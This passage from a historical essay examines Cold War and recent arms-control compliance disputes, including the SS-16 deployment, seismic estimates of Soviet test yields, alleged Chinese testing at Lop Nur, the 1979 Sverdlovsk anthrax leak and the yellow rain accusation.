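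Russian accounts go further. Missilery.info, a website on missile history, reports that the first two SS-16 regiments went on duty at Plesetsk on 21 February 1976, and names their commanders. It gives a total of seven regiments, apparently with six launchers each, and dates their withdrawal to 1986. The reference entry *Temp-2S, 15Ž42, RS-14, SS-16 Sinner*, which cites a book that Podvig edited, gives the same starting date. However, it reports that the Soviet military never formally accepted the missile into service, while Missilery.info reports that it did.

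The number of missiles deployed is less certain than the dates. Seven regiments of six launchers make 42 launchers, while American publications cited by Missilery.info put the deployment at 50 to 100 missiles. Both figures could be right if the regiments had spare missiles, but neither source shows that they did. Missilery.info's entry on the SS-16 also carelessly includes paragraphs about an unrelated air-defence missile. The two accounts may draw on the same Russian books, so their agreement on the date is not independent confirmation.

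If the regiments existed, the Soviet declaration of June 1979 is hard to defend. It listed 1,398 launchers for intercontinental missiles, all of them fixed and none mobile. SALT II did not count launchers used only for testing and training, and Soviet officials might have put the Plesetsk launchers in that category, but the exemption would not cover regiments on combat duty.

The Russian accounts make it likely that the Soviet Union kept a small SS-16 force at Plesetsk for several years after promising not to deploy the missile. They do not establish the size of the force or show that the Soviet Union was still producing SS-16s. Reagan's finding of a "probable" violation was fair given the evidence he had.

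### Launcher totals and the Backfire bomber

Two of Reagan's other SALT II charges involved counting. The treaty would have capped each side's missile launchers and heavy bombers at 2,400 and later at 2,250. Because it never entered into force, the United States held the Soviet Union only to the number it had when the treaty was signed, which was 2,504 (1,398 land-based launchers, 950 submarine launchers and 156 bombers). Reagan reported in 1987 that the Soviet Union had exceeded the permitted number. A small excess over 2,504 would matter little militarily, but any excess is a clear violation.

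The charges about the Backfire, a Soviet bomber, were weaker. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, promised in 1979 to build no more than 30 a year and not to make the aircraft able to reach the United States. Reagan concluded that Soviet factories had built slightly more than 30 a year until 1984. He also objected to the Soviet air force's temporary use of Arctic bases in 1983 and 1984. But naval Backfires had used those bases since 1975, before Brezhnev's promise, and the objection relied on an American estimate of the bomber's range. Reagan called the Arctic flights inconsistent with the promise but did not list them among his four SALT II violations.

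### A nationwide missile defence

Reagan cited the Krasnoyarsk radar and four other activities as reasons to suspect that the Soviet Union might be preparing a nationwide defence. He did not call any of those four a certain violation.

| Activity | Rule in the ABM Treaty | American finding, 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Radars and other components that crews could set up in months | No mobile land-based components | Potential violation |
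| Faster reloading of interceptor launchers | No automatic or similar systems for rapid reload | Ambiguous |
| Modern air-defence missiles that might stop warheads | No such capability for air-defence weapons | Insufficient evidence |
| Operating air-defence radars during missile defence tests | No testing of air-defence weapons against missiles | Probable violation |

Each activity would make it easier to expand a defence quickly. The treaty capped deployed interceptors at 100 but did not limit stored ones, so fast reloading could have made the cap much less useful. Air-defence missiles were a greater worry because the Soviet Union already had them all over the country. If they could also destroy warheads, much of a nationwide defence would already be in place.

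Soviet documents lend some support to the charge about mobile components. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs Soviet missile defence plans from documents that Katayev collected. The radar behind the American accusation belonged to the S-225, a short-range system that Soviet engineers had worked on since the early 1960s. Crews could move it to a new site, though whether that made it "mobile" under the treaty is debatable. The government cancelled the S-225 in the early 1980s and in July 1985 backed a successor, the S-550, which Podvig describes as mobile or at least relocatable. The S-550 was meant to protect particular important sites, and testing a mobile version would have broken the treaty.

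The S-550 was part of D-20, a large research programme that the leadership approved in the same month, partly in response to Reagan's missile defence programme. D-20 was supposed to have the technology for a layered defence ready by 1995 in case the country needed one, but the decision did not commit the government to deploying anything. Podvig also found that the government had approved the A-235 project in 1978. It was meant to extend missile defence beyond Moscow to "main administrative centers and military objects", more than the treaty's single site could cover. The A-235 was still being designed in 1985, and work on it slowed sharply from 1987. American officials were right that Soviet engineers were designing wider defences, but Podvig's documents describe research and development, and he found no decision to build a nationwide system.

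William T. Lee, a former US intelligence analyst, argued in *The ABM Treaty Charade* (1997) that such a system already existed. Drawing on the memoirs of Soviet designers and officers, he claimed that the Soviet Union had secretly given its SA-5 and SA-10 air-defence missiles a second role against warheads, with the large early-warning radars directing them. Lee's theory would explain some things that worried Reagan's officials, including the repeated use of air-defence radars during missile defence tests. It would also explain why no programme was visible, since the interceptors would have looked like ordinary air defences.

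Lee's argument is stronger on what the missiles might have done than on whether Soviet leaders relied on them. An air-defence missile with a nuclear warhead might destroy some incoming warheads, but that falls far short of a dependable national defence. The early-warning radars also tracked targets too coarsely to guide interceptors well on their own. Soviet planners did not act as if they had a working system. D-20 included a separate project to protect missile silos at very close range, and by 1987 Soviet studies had lowered their estimates of what even the Moscow system could do.

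Katayev's papers are one official's collection, and a secret role for air-defence missiles might have left traces in other archives. Still, from 1974 to 1990 he advised the party secretary responsible for the defence industry, and a nationwide system would have been one of that industry's largest projects. Podvig's account is more convincing than Lee's. Podvig also reports that crews began installing the new Moscow system's interceptors only in 1990 and did not finish until 1992. The Soviet military's slowness in completing even the defence that the treaty allowed is difficult to reconcile with Lee's account.

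## Seismic signals, fallout and nuclear tests

American analysts also depended on distant signals to check the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT). Seismometers all over the world register a test of that size, so analysts could hardly miss one, but it was hard to convert the strength of the shaking into a yield, the energy the explosion releases. In his noncompliance reports, Reagan told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit. Several American seismologists were already arguing that the government had misread the signals, and most of the later evidence supports them.

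### From magnitude to yield

An underground explosion sends out several kinds of seismic waves. The first to arrive are P waves, which travel through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains that seismologists divide the largest ground movement in the first few seconds by the duration of one wave cycle, take the logarithm and add a correction for distance. The average over many stations is the explosion's body-wave magnitude. A step of 1 on this scale means a tenfold difference in wave size.

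Seismologists then convert magnitude into yield with a formula based on explosions of known size. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, worked one out for Shagan River, the part of the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan where the Soviet Union held its largest tests under the treaty:

magnitude = 4.48 + 0.79 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The largest of these tests had magnitudes of about 6.2. Subtracting 4.48 and dividing by 0.79 gives 2.18, the logarithm of about 150 kilotons.

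The formula holds only for Shagan River. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, explains that hot and possibly partly molten rock beneath the Nevada test site absorbs much of the energy of P waves. The rock beneath the Soviet site is old, cold and solid, so it transmits them strongly. Sykes puts the resulting difference in magnitude at about 0.35 for explosions in the same type of rock. In practice it was 0.4 to 0.5, because most American tests took place in softer rock.

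American scientists had based their original formula on tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, so they needed to subtract this difference, known as the magnitude bias, before applying it to Soviet tests. Leaving out part of the correction has the same effect as adding that amount to the magnitude:

| Part of the site difference ignored | Calculation for magnitude 6.2 | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
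| None | (6.2 − 4.48) ÷ 0.79 = 2.18 | about 150 kilotons |
| 0.2 | (6.4 − 4.48) ÷ 0.79 = 2.43 | about 270 kilotons |
| 0.4 | (6.6 − 4.48) ÷ 0.79 = 2.68 | about 480 kilotons |

The United States had evidence of the problem from one of its own tests. In 1965 it exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, where the rock also transmits P waves well, and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

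### How the "likely violation" charge arose

Soon after the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific advisers agreed unanimously that it needed a site correction, but they recommended only about half of what the data suggested because they wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) reports that the official correction was 0.2 and that the evidence at the time pointed to at least 0.4. That difference of 0.2 was enough to make a legal test of 150 kilotons look like one of 270.

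A low correction reduced the risk of missing a violation but made false alarms more likely. That can be reasonable for a warning system, provided officials remember it when they interpret the results.

The magnitudes of the largest Soviet tests then rose, from 5.8 just after the limit took effect to 6.2 a few years later. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) used this rise to make the accusers' best argument. The tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as the earlier ones. Both groups came from the same site, so any error in the site correction affected them equally. Either the later tests had yields of about 300 kilotons, or the Soviet Union had spent almost three years testing at less than half the permitted level. The Heritage Foundation thought the second explanation hard to believe, given the Soviet record on other treaties. It also saw a military motive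 for larger tests, since new Soviet missiles carried warheads far more powerful than 150 kilotons.

The comparison between the two groups was sound, but the second explanation was correct. Sykes calculated that no test at Shagan River exceeded 120 kilotons between July 1973 and June 1979, a gap that began before the treaty. He found only three Soviet tests at any site from 1970 to June 1979 with yields between 120 and 400 kilotons, all in 1972 and 1973.

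The Soviet motive for exceeding the treaty's limit was also weaker than it looked. Both governments conducted large tests in the nearly two years between signing the treaty and the start of its limit. The Soviet tests included several of 500 kilotons or more on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. The director of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, told Congress in 1987 that American planners normally assumed the Soviet Union had tested its next generation of warheads in those years.

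### The evidence for a larger correction

Evernden, a government seismologist, and Marsh, a defence analyst, described several ways to estimate the site difference. One used surface waves, which the hot rock under Nevada hardly weakens. For 33 Soviet explosions, they found that uncorrected P waves gave yields three to four times higher than surface waves did. A correction of about 0.45 made the two agree for Semipalatinsk.

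An explosion may release stress already stored in the rock, which changes the size of the surface waves and can make them misleading. Another method avoided this problem by using the travel times of P waves. Hot rock both slows and weakens P waves, so their travel times show how much they weaken. Soviet seismologists had published arrival times from a station at Semipalatinsk for decades, and these also gave a correction of 0.45.

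Evernden and Marsh found further support in weapon design. A thermonuclear weapon has a small nuclear "primary" that sets off a larger second stage, and designers test primaries often. Without a correction, the early Soviet programme appeared to have no tests between 10 and 14 kilotons and to concentrate on yields of around 100 kilotons. A correction above 0.35 made it look much like the American programme. This argument is weaker than the seismic ones because it assumes that Soviet designers worked as American designers did.

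Evernden and Marsh found that even with a correction of 0.45, the five largest tests at Semipalatinsk averaged about 175 kilotons. This was above the 150-kiloton limit and complicated the case that the Soviet Union had complied. They thought local rock properties or a small error in the formula probably explained the excess, but they could not prove it. They also argued that Soviet designers would gain nothing from testing at 175 kilotons rather than 150.

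### A divided government

Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, recalls that the agencies split three against three. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense believed that a violation was probable, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. Reagan broke the tie in favour of charging a violation. Hafemeister believes that officials politicised the process to resist pressure for a complete test ban. He was on the losing side, but so was the Energy Department, which ran the weapons laboratories and had little reason to help the case for a ban.

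Officials who supported the charge relied heavily on uncertainty. They described American yield estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, so a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a House committee that a violation was likely because the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. But being unable to verify compliance is not evidence of a violation.

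Van der Vink, who had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, and Paine, who worked for an environmental group, answered that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 kilotons or below. A government planning to cheat could not know whether the estimate would be too high or too low, and a 200-kiloton test might look like 250. The Office of Technology Assessment added that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above 150 kilotons, and that the same methods put a similar number of American tests over the limit. If a country tests at the limit, about half of its tests should measure slightly above it.

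These replies deal well with random error but not with a mistaken site correction, which shifts every estimate in the same direction however many tests there are. The best remedy was to measure an explosion at the Soviet site directly.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to measure the yield of nuclear tests with a technique called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the nuclear device. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration said the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The technique needs careful preparation, because for a test near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance to the cable changes the result by about 50 kilotons.

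In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a device at their own test site while visiting scientists from the other country took measurements. The Soviet explosion was at Shagan River on 14 September. Both governments kept the results secret, but the New York Times reported that American equipment had measured 115 kilotons and Soviet equipment 122. Sykes and a colleague found that these figures fitted their existing formulas for the site.

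CORRTEX measured the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit, according to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite. Distant Soviet seismometers gave 140 kilotons, which the Soviet news agency TASS said was the planned yield.

A single explosion provides little evidence for calibrating a whole test site, but in 1989 Bocharov and two other Soviet specialists published data on underground explosions at Semipalatinsk between 1961 and 1972. The Heritage Foundation had warned that Moscow might supply false yields to make its later tests look smaller. Sykes could check for this because he had derived one formula using Bocharov's figures and another using only explosions elsewhere, and the two were almost identical. For explosions that Bocharov listed at 165, 140 and 16 kilotons, Sykes calculated 154, 138 and 18. These close matches make serious falsification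 unlikely.

### Did any test exceed the limit?

Sykes estimated yields by combining P waves with another type of wave that travels through the Earth's crust. His estimates for five tests at Shagan River from 1976 to mid-1988 were above the 150-kiloton limit, at 157, 158, 162, 169 and 170 kilotons. He judged all five consistent with compliance, because errors of this size are normal for his method. He could not rule out a breach of 10 per cent or less, and named the tests of 18 August 1979 and 27 October 1984 as the most likely breaches. The treaty's allowance for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year might have covered these. His method could identify a larger violation. He estimated a test in July 1973, before the limit applied, at 193 kilotons and was confident that it had exceeded 150.

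No known Russian data show a test above the limit after it took effect, but this is limited support for Soviet compliance because Bocharov's list ends before then, in 1972. Soviet officials also gave Washington the yields of five other past tests, but these were still secret when Sykes wrote. The evidence for compliance therefore comes mainly from seismic estimates, with Soviet figures confirming their calibration. This evidence is enough to reject the Heritage Foundation's claim of repeated tests at about 300 kilotons.

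President George H. W. Bush's administration grudgingly dropped the "likely violation" finding in February 1990, but still wrote in its report that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit. Hafemeister says the CORRTEX measurements were needed to change the government's position, although Evernden and Sykes had already worked out the right correction from seismic data. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September.

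### Radioactive leaks

The United States also charged, correctly, that some Soviet underground tests spread radioactive debris across borders, in breach of the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The Johnson administration announced a "technical violation" in the mid-1960s. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, later acknowledged that detectors outside the Soviet Union had picked up radioactive material from its tests. He called these cases "matters of stretching the limits of the agreement" rather than clear violations, but the treaty set no minimum amount of debris for a violation.

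Soviet engineers had trouble containing tests until the end of the programme. In February 1989, two explosions at Semipalatinsk leaked, and a radioactive cloud drifted over a town about 70 kilometres away. The accident started a popular movement against testing there, and the Kazakh government closed the site in 1991. American tests leaked too, including Baneberry, a 10-kiloton explosion in Nevada that accidentally threw radioactive dust into the air in December 1970.

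The leaks mattered for public health, one of the treaty's concerns, but had little military importance. Debris that reached other countries gave the Soviet Union no advantage and could help foreign analysts study its weapons.

A later account suggests that American monitors may have missed a different kind of breach. Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, reports that Boris Litvinov, a leading Soviet weapons designer, told an American colleague about tiny nuclear experiments in shallow trenches, which crews then covered using bulldozers. If any took place after 1963, they broke the treaty. Schneider gives no dates, and the story is second-hand.

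### Claims of secret tests since 2019

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it is not in force because nine states that must ratify it have not done so. Russia and China say they observe moratoria on testing. The United States judges them by a "zero-yield" standard, which rules out any experiment that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

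American officials began accusing Russia publicly in 2019, when the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency said it was "probably" not meeting this standard. Schneider, who wants the United States to resume testing, quotes a 2020 State Department report as saying that Russia had conducted experiments with a nuclear yield. In the same report, the department said it did not know how many self-sustaining experiments, "if any", Russia had carried out in 2019. In November 2025, Senator Tom Cotton said the CIA believed both Russia and China had conducted tests above zero yield.

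Seismology is almost no help in checking the Russian claims, since such experiments may release no more energy than a few kilograms of explosive. Statements by Russian insiders are more informative. Schneider cites a 2000 book by Russian weapons designers that describes "hydronuclear" experiments, which release very little nuclear energy, at Novaya Zemlya since 1994. He also believes that Russian officials count only explosions of a ton or more as nuclear tests. If so, the dispute is partly about definitions.

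The accusation against China is more specific. On 6 February 2026, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons", as quoted in *Nuclear Weapons Test Monitor Finds No Evidence for US Claim*. Eleven days later, Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw put the time at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time and the magnitude at about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. A station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded the signal. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes Yeaw as saying that it was almost certainly "a singular explosion", and reports that independent experts did not immediately agree.

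The CTBTO (2026), the international organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network, confirmed that its instruments had detected two very small events at that time. They were 12 seconds apart, which is hard to reconcile with a single explosion. Its coordinates put them about 60 kilometres apart, though locations for such weak signals are imprecise. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, and both events were far below that level. The organisation said it could not confidently determine their cause from these data alone.

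Yeaw attributed the weak signal to decoupling, in which a country explodes a device inside a large underground cavity. Much of the energy then heats and compresses the air instead of shaking the rock, which can reduce the signal nearly a hundredfold (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026). According to Kitov's *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026), the Soviet Union used decoupling at Azgir, north of the Caspian Sea, to hide a nuclear explosion from all seismometers outside the country.

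The yield needed to produce a given signal therefore depends heavily on the cavity. A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to less than 10 tons under Sykes's formula for a device packed tightly in hard rock, while his figures imply about 1.5 kilotons for a fully decoupled explosion in salt. The alleged yield falls between these bounds, which are rough because they extend his formula to much smaller explosions and a different site. The seismic data are thus compatible with the American claim but are not strong evidence for it.

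Other evidence has not settled the matter. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found that satellite images neither supported nor disproved the accusation. Kitov searched the monitoring network's records from 21 to 23 June 2020 with a more sensitive method, which compares faint signals with those of known events nearby. He found about 30 small events across a wide region around Lop Nur, most at hours that suggest mining. He did not know the exact time of the alleged test and did not identify any explosion as nuclear, but his results show that small seismic events are common there.

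American scientists are trying to get better at recognising decoupled tests. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports that the US government set off chemical explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to help it detect low-yield nuclear explosions. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the allegation against China. Better data may help analysts tell a muffled explosion from an earthquake, but chemical and nuclear explosions produce similar seismic waves. Proof of a nuclear test would probably require escaped radioactive material or an inspection of the site. The treaty's inspectors cannot go to Lop Nur until the treaty enters into force.

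## Disease outbreaks, laboratory samples and two disputed cases

Satellites and seismometers could do little to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which had no inspectors. Two of the gravest American accusations under it therefore rested on sick people, dead animals, laboratory samples and witnesses. American agencies blamed a 1979 outbreak of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk on a leak from a military laboratory, and they were right. The United States also accused Soviet allies of spraying a poison known as "yellow rain" on villages in Southeast Asia, an accusation that was probably wrong. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped to bring about the BWC, investigated both cases.

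### The tainted-meat story

In the spring of 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million. Anthrax is a bacterial disease, mainly of livestock, and its spores can survive for decades. People catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or by breathing in spores. The dispute was over how the victims were infected, because meat from naturally infected animals can reach a city, while a cloud of spores over a city almost certainly comes from a laboratory or a weapon.

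Western newspapers reported the outbreak early in 1980. Later that year, Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals reported that livestock south of the city had caught anthrax and that people had fallen ill from eating the meat or touching the animals. American agencies believed that the victims had inhaled spores from Compound 19, a military microbiology institute in the south of the city. A leak would have shown that the Soviet military was handling anthrax in a form that could drift through the air and that officials were hiding this, but it would not by itself have broken the BWC, which allows work on vaccines.

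In 1983 Meselson began asking to visit Sverdlovsk. In 1986 Soviet officials invited him to Moscow instead, where he met four physicians who had dealt with the outbreak. Two of them came to the United States in 1988 and described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal and 17 of the skin. All 64 deaths were among the intestinal cases. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, recall that those of them who attended the American meetings found the physicians' case plausible but wanted more evidence from autopsies and from the pattern of the disease.

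Several facts supported the Soviet account. Anthrax had occurred among the region's livestock since before 1917, and animals south of the city had died of it in April 1979. Local officials had acted as if meat were the cause, putting up warning posters and burning uninspected meat at highway checkpoints. The timing also seemed to fit infected meat that stayed in circulation better than a single leak. People fell ill over almost six weeks, whereas the little evidence on humans suggested that inhaled anthrax takes two to six days to cause symptoms.

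Experiments on monkeys had already weakened the argument from timing by showing that spores can lie in the lungs for weeks before causing disease. A bigger problem was that the whole account came from people the Soviet government had chosen to present it. No outsider had examined a victim's tissue or seen a list of the dead. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that as late as December 1989, Soviet officials privately decided to keep attributing the outbreak to natural causes.

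### The autopsies

The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records. But Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, two Sverdlovsk pathologists who had taken part in the 1979 autopsies, still had organs and tissue from 42 victims. In June 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, Meselson brought a team to the city for two weeks. Two team members re-examined the samples with Abramova and Grinberg.

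*Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* (Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues, 1993) reported that the lymph nodes in the chest had bled in all 42 victims, while those serving the gut were inflamed in only nine. Lymph nodes filter fluid from nearby organs, so damage to them suggests where an infection entered. Bacteria swallowed with food should have damaged the nodes around the gut much more often.

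Of the 42 victims, 39 had bleeding lesions in the gut wall, which might seem to favour the meat story. The pathologists concluded, however, that the bacteria had reached the gut through the bloodstream, which had also carried them to the membranes around the brain in 21 victims. Meselson (1993), in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*, concedes that nobody had published a comparable study of confirmed intestinal anthrax, but infected meat is still a very hard way to explain damage to the chest nodes in every case.

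### How the map and the wind fixed the date and the source

The autopsies indicated how the victims had caught anthrax but not where the spores had come from. To find out, Meselson's team had to rebuild the records that the KGB had taken. The Russian government had a list of 68 people who had died, which it used to compensate their families. The team compared this list with graves, pathologists' notes and surviving hospital lists. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, led interviews with the relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their families. The team identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. It knew where 66 of the 77 had lived and worked.

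Meselson and colleagues then worked out the date and the source in five steps:

1. **The week.** Most of the patients lived and worked in the southern part of the city, but nine did neither. Five of these nine had attended classes for military reservists at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. One set of diary notes showed that the classes began at 8.30 on Monday 2 April, and the reservists went home every evening. If they breathed in the spores at the base, they did so in the daytime that week.
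2. **The strip.** The team marked where each patient had probably been during the day that week. It placed day workers at their workplaces, reservists at the base, and pensioners and night workers at home. Fifty-seven of the 66 fell within a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Three others worked outside the strip but lived in it.
3. **The animals.** Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages, and all six lay on a continuation of the same line, the farthest about 50 kilometres from Compound 19. The line ran from north-north-west to south-south-east.
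4. **The wind.** The city's airport had recorded the wind every three hours. Between the reservists' arrival and the first recorded human illness on 4 April, it blew along the line only on 2 April, from about 4 in the morning until 7 in the evening. For the rest of April, fewer than 2 per cent of the readings showed a wind from that direction.
5. **The source.** The spores must have started from the upwind end of the strip, where Compound 19 stood.

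The dating depends a good deal on five reservists, but the animal deaths provide a separate check. In Abramovo, the most distant village, the first two sheep with a confirmed diagnosis died on 5 April, three days after the wind blew from Compound 19 towards the village.

The chairman of Russia's committee on biological and chemical disarmament objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have caused far more cases close by than farther downwind. Meselson and colleagues answered with a standard model of how a cloud spreads in the wind. The dose along the cloud's centre line falls by a factor of 40 between 300 metres and 3 kilometres from the source. But the cloud also widens and reaches more people at lower doses, so total exposure across its full width falls only by a factor of four.

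They used the same model to estimate the size of the leak from a ceramics workshop about 2.8 kilometres downwind, where roughly 2 per cent of 450 workers fell victim. If half of all people would die after inhaling 8,000 spores, and people differ in susceptibility as widely as monkeys did in one large experiment, nine spores would be enough to kill 2 per cent. According to the model, a worker there inhaled a little over two spores for every billion released:

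9 spores ÷ 2.25 per billion = 4 billion spores released

Other assumptions about the lethal dose raise this figure 150-fold. The leak therefore weighed somewhere between a few milligrams and nearly a gram.

A leak this small could have come from either vaccine testing or weapons production. Officers at the laboratory told Russian journalists that they had been developing a better vaccine in 1979, and testing a vaccine might involve exposing animals to an aerosol of spores. *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, in The Moscow Times, reported that Meselson called the 1994 findings "definitive proof". He was right about the source of the leak, but proving that there was a weapons program required other evidence.

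None of the patients in these studies was younger than 24, and nobody has fully explained why. Older people may be more susceptible, and early twentieth-century outbreaks in Russian villages showed a similar pattern. According to later accounts, a problem with an air filter caused the leak. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* repeats a version in which workers removed a clogged filter, failed to replace it and ran the machinery for several hours. It also mentions claims of about 105 deaths and of a thousand. The lower count from Meselson's team is more reliable because the team checked it against several separate records, although the team did no interviews inside Compound 19. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged a military cause in May 1992, but Russian generals continued to doubt it.

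### Genes from preserved tissue

Pathologists had fixed the victims' tissue in formalin, which damages DNA, but geneticists recovered enough to study the bacteria. In *PCR analysis of tissue samples from the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax victims* (1998), Jackson, Hugh-Jones and colleagues examined a gene region that varies between strains. Each strain has only one version of this region, and the tissue samples contained at least four of the five versions then known. One infected herd would be an unlikely source of so many strains, while a laboratory might keep several.

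In *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*, Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues (2008) later identified a dominant strain in some of the victims. This finding was consistent with claims that the leak involved Anthrax 836, a Soviet weapons strain that scientists had isolated from a rodent in Kirov in the 1950s.

Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, reconstructed most of the anthrax genome from the tissue of two victims. Only 1.2 per cent of the DNA they sequenced came from the anthrax bacterium, but this was enough to cover 99 per cent of a reference genome. They found no mutations that cause drug resistance and no traces of genetic engineering. In their view, the Soviet program had chosen a dangerous natural strain and altered it as little as possible, because the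 bacterium tends to weaken when laboratories keep growing it.

Sequencing also showed no mixture of strains in these two victims. This does not contradict the 1998 finding of mixed strains in other victims, since these two had shown no mixture then either, and the others' samples held too little DNA to sequence. The genetic evidence adds less to the case than the map does, because a weapons laboratory might use an unaltered natural strain, but a sick cow would also carry one.

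### The yellow rain accusation

On 13 September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. In two reports the following year, Haig and his successor, George Shultz, wrote that Soviet-backed Laotian and Vietnamese forces were using trichothecenes, poisons that certain moulds produce, against villagers and resistance fighters. If true, this would have breached both the Geneva Protocol and the BWC. Reagan repeated the charge in his noncompliance reports.

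According to *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008), the two reports listed about 400 alleged attacks between 1975 and June 1982, nearly two-thirds of them in Laos and most of the rest in Cambodia. The alleged victims in Laos were mainly Hmong, a highland people from whom the CIA had recruited an army during the Vietnam War. Many Hmong went on fighting after the Americans left in 1975, came under heavy attack and fled to camps in Thailand. Most of the claims from Cambodia came from soldiers of the Khmer Rouge, which a Vietnamese invasion had driven from power.

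No Western observer saw an attack, so American officials relied on refugees' accounts and the samples they handed over. In June 1979, two diplomats interviewed 22 Hmong refugees, 19 of whom described a yellowish poison. Two refugees gave the diplomats leaves with yellow spots about three millimetres across. An Army medical team interviewed 38 more refugees that October, but its interpreters chose only those who said they had witnessed chemical attacks. The first question on the team's questionnaire was about the refugee's health before "this incident", which presupposed that one had occurred.

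The physical evidence Haig announced was a single sample of leaf and stem from Cambodia. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) traces its history through declassified memoranda. Army staff had noted mould on the sample before a laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported trichothecenes in it. Army intelligence analysts thought it "ill-advised" to publish the result before anyone had confirmed it. Richard Burt, a senior State Department official, nevertheless wrote to Haig about a strategy for "securing the maximum impact from this issue", and Haig gave his speech ten days later.

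### Toxins that other laboratories could not find

The Minnesota laboratory later reported trichothecenes in more samples, including nearly 40 per cent of about 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims. A laboratory at Rutgers University found them in a yellow powder from Laos. Government laboratories then developed stricter versions of the same test and got very different results.

| Laboratory | Samples from alleged attacks | Samples with trichothecenes |
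|---|---|---|
| US Army Chemical Systems Laboratory | 251 environmental | 0 |
| Porton Down (Britain) | about 50 environmental, 20 from people | 0 |
| Swedish defence research institute | about 50 | 0 |

A French defence laboratory also found none. The most telling comparison involved a yellow sample from Laos, in which the Minnesota laboratory had reported 143 parts per million of the trichothecene T-2, the highest level it found in any sample. The Army and Porton Down each tested a portion with methods that should have detected a few parts per million, and neither found any.

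American intelligence analysts suggested that the toxins had broken down before the later tests. Meselson and Robinson reply that pure T-2 is stable and that no experiment has shown it decaying under these storage conditions. T-2 does, however, disappear quickly from the body. In monkeys, one of its breakdown products was a useful sign of poisoning for only about six hours, but refugees usually gave blood weeks after an alleged attack. The Minnesota laboratory had also worked with large amounts of trichothecenes for years, so traces on its equipment might have contaminated the samples.

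Some of the toxins may have been real but naturally occurring, although Haig had said that they did not occur in the region. Canadian scientists later found trichothecenes in the blood of five of 270 people in Thailand who had neither claimed exposure nor been near an alleged attack, and Porton Down found them in Thai food crops.

Published accounts still disagree on how many control samples, taken from people with no alleged exposure, tested positive. Meselson and Robinson cite a 1987 Army intelligence report that listed 24 of 146 controls as positive. *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* (Katz and Singer, 2007) reports that every control was negative and that 26 of 146 alleged victims were positive. Because both totals are 146, the two accounts may describe the same samples under different labels. If the 1987 report is right, the blood tests are worthless as evidence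 of an attack. Nobody has published an audit of the original laboratory records that would settle the matter.

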